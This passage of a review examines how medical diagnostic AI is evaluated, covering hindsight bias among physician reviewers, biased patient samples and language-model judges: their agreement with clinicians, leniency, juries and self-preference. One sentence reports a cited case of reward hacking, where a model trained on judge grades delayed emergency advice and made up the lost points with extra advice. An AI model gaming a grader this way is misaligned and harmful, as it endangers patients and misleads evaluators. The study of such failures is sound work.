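| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, physicians who were told of a bad outcome put its probability at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those told no outcome. There was no significant difference in the fourth case, a headache with excellent care. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a similar experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee GPs, in which the same decisions received an average mark of 5.25 out of 10 after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one.

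In the Dutch results, physicians judged the injury and chest pain cases more leniently when they knew the outcome was good than when they didn't know the outcome. This casts doubt on the argument in *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process*, a plan for a record review, that outcomes could not have influenced its reviewers in most cases because most of the errors had caused no harm.

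Hindsight affects judgments of the doctor and the AI differently because the patient received only the doctor's treatment. If the calf patient's doctor sends her home, an AI's advice to go to the emergency department looks wise if she collapses and wasteful if she recovers from a strain.

### What reviewers can be kept from knowing

Someone outside the panel can hide the outcome fairly easily by removing everything recorded after the decision. Different physicians should then use the full record to set the final diagnosis.

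The treating doctor's decision is harder to hide, because it shapes the record. A doctor who suspects a strain, for example, asks about exercise and may not measure the calf. In the K Health study, the reviewers also read the video call, in which a doctor may well explain the diagnosis to the patient. A better procedure would have reviewers use the patient's initial answers to give their own diagnosis and urgency level, as Fraser and colleagues' physicians did. Before learning anything more, they would then grade the doctor's and the AI's recommendations, unlabelled and in the same format.

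Even then, some reviewers will recognise the AI. When asked who had written each list, one of Brodeur and colleagues' graders answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of them, but about 93% of the guesses that grader did make were right. In the AMIE study, where physicians also compared treatment plans, they guessed in 84% of cases and were right in about 70% of those. AI authorship seems harder to recognise in short lists of diagnoses than in whole plans.

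### Real visits compared with vignettes

Real visits include things that vignettes tend to leave out, such as patients who change their story or have several illnesses at once. But the patients included in the analysis may be far from typical.

| System | Starting group | Analysed | Main groups left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| K Health | 1,023 visits | 461 (45%) | Other symptoms; visits where the AI was unsure |
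| Ada | 143 patients | 30 (21%) | Critically ill patients; injuries; unclear diagnoses |
| AMIE | 1,452 visits | 98 (7%) | Emergencies; pregnancy; mental health; people who didn't volunteer |
| o1 | 80 admitted patients | 76 (95%) | Everyone the hospital sent home |
| Doctronic | Not reported | 500 | Incomplete records |

None of these samples can show how safely an AI handles the full range of people who might use it. The o1 sample, for instance, has no patients with minor illnesses, so it can't show whether the AI raises unnecessary alarms about them. All five samples are also poorly suited to measuring rare dangers. Doctronic's reviewer found no potentially harmful errors by the AI in the 97 disputed visits, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Researchers who write vignettes can instead include as many emergencies as they need.

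Real records also lack a ready-made comparison between physicians, because usually only one doctor made each decision. Researchers can give the record to other physicians, as Fraser's and Brodeur's teams did, but those physicians face much the same limits as they would with a vignette. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that o1's task was to give second opinions, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. To find out whether patients do better when they or their doctors follow an AI's advice, researchers would have to provide the advice for some patients and not others, then compare their outcomes.

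## Language models in place of physician raters

K Health's reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each visit, so one physician working at that pace would need about 1,100 hours to grade 3,334 diagnoses. Language models grade faster and more cheaply, and researchers increasingly use them as judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 healthcare studies that did so. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that no human expert checked the judge in 13 of those studies.

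A model can also reduce the physicians' work without replacing them. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, language models sorted emergency department records before a physician looked for missed diagnoses. This sorting would have cut the physician's time from 24 hours to 12.2, although up to a fifth of the missed diagnoses could have gone unreviewed.

### What the judge receives and returns

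The judging model usually receives the case, the reference answer, a scoring guide and the AI's answer, and returns a match decision or a grade. Models do the narrower tasks well. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for several such tasks, including finding a diagnosis's position in a list. When a clinician checked the results, the F1 was at least 0.97 for each task.

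In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), the judge must label each diagnosis as exact, acceptable or unmatched, and grade the whole list from 0 to 3. Only the final diagnosis and its near-synonyms count as exact. In the calf case, cellulitis would be acceptable and muscle strain unmatched.

A language model used as a judge can agree well with physicians overall and still be too lenient. In *ROUNDS* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched free-text diagnoses to a list of options without being told which was correct. Two resident physicians checked 70 of its decisions. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of their ratings (kappa 0.72) and agreed with each other on 84.6% of the diagnoses (kappa 0.75). But they confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge accepted, so its errors would tend to raise an AI's score.

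Grading a whole answer is harder than matching a diagnosis name. The scoping review reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting facts from notes, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety, where physicians also agree less with each other. Better instructions make grading more accurate. *Artificial Authority* describes a GPT-4o judge whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when researchers added examples graded by experts, and to 0.62 with scoring guidelines.

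### A jury of three models

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a jury of three 2025 models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) using 300 cases from South African public hospitals. The study is meant to inform AI testing in low- and middle-income countries.

For each case, a panel of two internists or two paediatricians agreed on its own diagnoses and then graded an AI's diagnoses from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A jury of three language models used the same scales, with the panel's diagnoses and reasoning as the reference, and the researchers averaged the three models' grades. The jury graded 3,334 diagnoses by AI systems and hospital doctors. The expert panels graded 330 of these, and a separate re-scoring panel graded 30 of those 330 again.

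| | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank correlation with the expert panel** | | | | |
| Jury | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Re-scoring panel | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| **Weighted kappa with the expert panel** | | | | |
| Jury | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Jury after recalibration | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Re-scoring panel | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
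| **Points below the expert panel's average grade** | | | | |
| Jury | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Re-scoring panel | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the answers in the same order, regardless of how strictly each one grades. The jury ranked the diagnoses in much the same order as the experts but gave lower grades. When Rouillard and colleagues compared the jury with the re-scoring panel on the same 30 diagnoses, the jury's advantage in rank correlation was clear only for reasoning. The panel's results come from only those 30 diagnoses, and the interval for its first correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.67.

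To correct the jury's strictness, the researchers recalibrated its grades with isotonic regression, which replaces each grade with the value that best predicts the experts' grade, without reversing the order of the grades. They fitted it on four fifths of the diagnoses and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every fifth. The average gap disappeared, and the typical error for safety fell from about 1.7 points to 1.3, which is still large on a five-point scale. The recalibrated jury matched or beat the re-scoring panel on most measures. That comparison favours the jury, because the researchers did not recalibrate the re-scoring panel's grades to match the expert panel's.

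Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which another rater's safety grade was at least three points higher than an expert panel grade of 1 or 2. The rate was 4.2% for the jury and 16.7% for the re-scoring panel. These figures are consistent with 4 errors in 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury and 2 in 12 for the panel. With so few diagnoses, the panel's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Strictness also lowers the rate, since a judge that gives everything a low grade never rates a dangerous diagnosis as safe. The rates are based on grades from before recalibration, so they don't show how often the recalibrated jury would make severe errors.

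Using three models gave little extra protection against severe errors. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of those. o3 alone had a severe error rate of 3.2%, lower than the jury's. Some of these errors resulted from the panel's own oversight or from missing information. In one case the expert panel had overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis that was in the answer, and in another the jury didn't have the patient's age, which the panel considered important for treating a stroke.

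The jury may be more useful for comparing systems than for grading single answers. Its ranking of eight sources of diagnoses was close to the experts', with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 before recalibration and 0.82 after (1 means the same order).

### GPT-5.2 as a judge in SAFE-Triage

The automated judge in SAFE-Triage did much worse on single answers. Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the same 40 cases as the two critical care clinicians, on the same six-point scale. They had it grade each item seven times and used the median. GPT-5.2's scores averaged 4.54 for the prompted tool and 4.24 for the rule-based tool, compared with 5.75 and 4.63 from the clinicians.

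A strict judge can still be useful if it ranks the answers in the right order. But the rank correlation with the clinicians, averaged over the 13 dimensions, was only 0.190 for the prompted tool and 0.186 for the rule-based one. These averages use absolute values, so ranking the answers in the opposite order to the clinicians on a dimension would count as agreement. With 40 cases, unrelated grades would average about 0.13 by this method.

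The language model judge did better on clinical content than on fluency. For the rule-based tool, the correlation with the clinicians' grades was 0.479 for diagnosis and 0.312 for urgency advice, but 0.010 for fluency. Part of the problem is that the clinicians gave the prompted tool nearly all 5s and 6s, which left little difference for a judge to detect.

The researchers then gave the judge the clinicians' corrected version of each of the rule-based tool's outputs. The correlation rose to 0.730 for urgency advice and fell to 0.39 for diagnosis, although the paper's discussion says that the correlation for diagnosis improved. The gain for urgency may be partly circular, because the clinicians who wrote the corrections had also given the grades. The judge could therefore tell from a changed urgency level that they disliked the original.

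### Checking Ada's results in Portugal

*Large language models for automatable real-world performance monitoring of diagnostic decision support* compares GPT-5 with manual review by doctors on 498 visits from a prospective study of the Ada app in Portugal's largest private hospital network. Reviewers first had to decide whether a record contained a diagnosis that could fairly test the app, then find the matching condition in Ada's library.

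GPT-5 agreed with the doctors on whether to accept a record in 84.7% of cases (kappa 0.57). Accepting every record would have produced 77.3% agreement. GPT-5 accepted 38 of the 113 records that the doctors had excluded, such as visits about a different complaint from the one the patient had entered in the app. It did much better on the second task, choosing a condition. In the 347 records that both GPT-5 and the doctors accepted, it chose the same condition as the doctors in 93.6% and a plausible alternative in another 3.5%.

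| Ada's top-three score | Doctors' review | GPT-5's review |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, all accepted records | 73.2% | 67.3% |
| Original version, 346 shared records | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Experimental version, all accepted records | 69.1% | 69.1% |

For the original version, most of the gap between the doctors' and GPT-5's results comes from which records each chose. Among records chosen by only one reviewer, the app's top three matched in 30 of the doctors' 39 but only 12 of GPT-5's 39. The two reviews also differed on which version scored higher, though neither lead was statistically significant. The abstract mentions one significant difference between the reviews, for top-five scores, but the study's supplement shows two. It would be sensible for doctors to select the records and GPT-5 to match the conditions.

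### A fair test of an automated judge

In November 2026, Abou Mrad and colleagues described how to compare a language model judge with clinicians. Several clinicians grade the same cases as the model, using the same scoring guide, without seeing its grades or each other's. Researchers can then compare the model's grades with the spread among the clinicians' grades, much as Kopanichuk and colleagues did for diagnoses.

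Suppose five physicians give the AI's list for the calf case grades of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their grades differ from one another by 0.8 points on average. A language model that gives the list a 3 differs from the physicians by 0.4 points on average, and one that gives it a 5 differs by 2.0. Over many cases, these averages show whether the model differs from the physicians more than they differ from one another.

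This comparison suits questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether an answer is complete enough. Other questions have a correct answer, such as whether the AI told the patient to seek emergency care. For these, Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to settle their disagreements first and then test the model against the agreed answer.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between physicians as the standard of comparison on five tasks. Grades counted as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales.

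| Task | Two physicians | Best of three general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point guide | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The last column makes the models look better than they would in a new study, because researchers don't know in advance which one will do best. On the 19-point guide, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller open model on physicians' grades. Training on 93 graded answers from only two cases raised its agreement on the same guide from 46% to 61%. A hospital can run this model on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere,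 but the model learns the biases of the physicians who graded the examples.

A language model used as a judge needs separate testing for each language and criterion. In *HealMed* (2026), the concordance between a model's grades and those of medical experts was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese, with 45 answers in each language. Rouillard and colleagues cite a study in Rwanda in which the best judges matched experts on only four of 11 criteria. Philipp and colleagues also warn that a judge's agreement with physicians may change when its developer updates the model.

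### Unsafe answers behind high agreement

In a hypothetical example, clinicians consider 10 of 200 AI answers unsafe. Judge A rates every answer safe. Judge B flags nine of the ten unsafe answers but also flags nine safe ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 95% |
| **Unsafe answers found** | **0 of 10** | **9 of 10** |
| Safe answers rejected | 0 of 190 | 9 of 190 |
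| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.62 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Judge A is useless for safety, yet its agreement is as high as Judge B's and its AC1 is slightly higher. Kappa shows the problem here, but the number of unsafe answers found is easier to understand.

Model judges can fail in this way in practice. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric advice system in which models agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the same models had to choose between pass and fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. *MAM-AI* (2026) guards against this by reporting a judge's agreement with physicians separately for criteria the physicians marked as met and those they marked as not met.

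Some language models find most of the errors that physicians find. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model assessed 1,285 replies to surgical patients' questions and identified 90.2% of those that physicians considered incorrect.

Missed errors matter more when developers use the judge to improve a system. If they keep the version with the highest grade, they may select for mistakes the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on such grades could delay telling a patient to call emergency services and recover the lost points by adding other advice. They recommend that clinicians who don't know the judge's grades compare the old and new versions on cases the developers have never used.

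### Judges from the same model family

A language model used as a judge may rate answers higher when they are written in its own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names removed. To separate bias from quality, they compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of the same answer.

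Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7 on average. Judges also favoured answers from their own developer's two models, by 1.27 places, but this average includes each model's own answers. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias only slightly, so they were probably responding to style or content rather than the model's name.

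Other studies found little or no such bias. In Rouillard and colleagues' jury, models graded diagnoses from their own developer at most 0.04 points higher. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference on the four tasks they tested. In *ROUNDS*, physicians agreed with GPT-5-mini's judgments about equally often for its own answers (78.9%) and other models' answers (81.0%). A judge's preferences may matter less when it grades against a reference answer or a detailed guide than when it ranks long answers by overall quality. Ansari and colleagues had no reference answers, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right.

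Researchers can also miss a model's bias toward its own answers if they compare only grades. GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. It probably graded every answer more strictly than the other judges did, so the grades alone would have suggested a bias against its own answers.

In SAFE-Triage, GPT-5.2 was both the judge and the model behind the prompted tool. Heerschap and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's grades favoured the prompted tool by 0.80 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.51, so there is no sign that GPT-5.2 was biased toward its own output. But both tools used OpenAI models to write their text, so the test can't rule out a bias toward OpenAI models in general.

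Researchers should choose a judge from a different model family where they can, but this doesn't remove errors that all the models share. In the paediatric evaluation, the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians. Physicians should therefore grade a random sample of the answers that every judge passed, as well as the answers on which the judges disagree.
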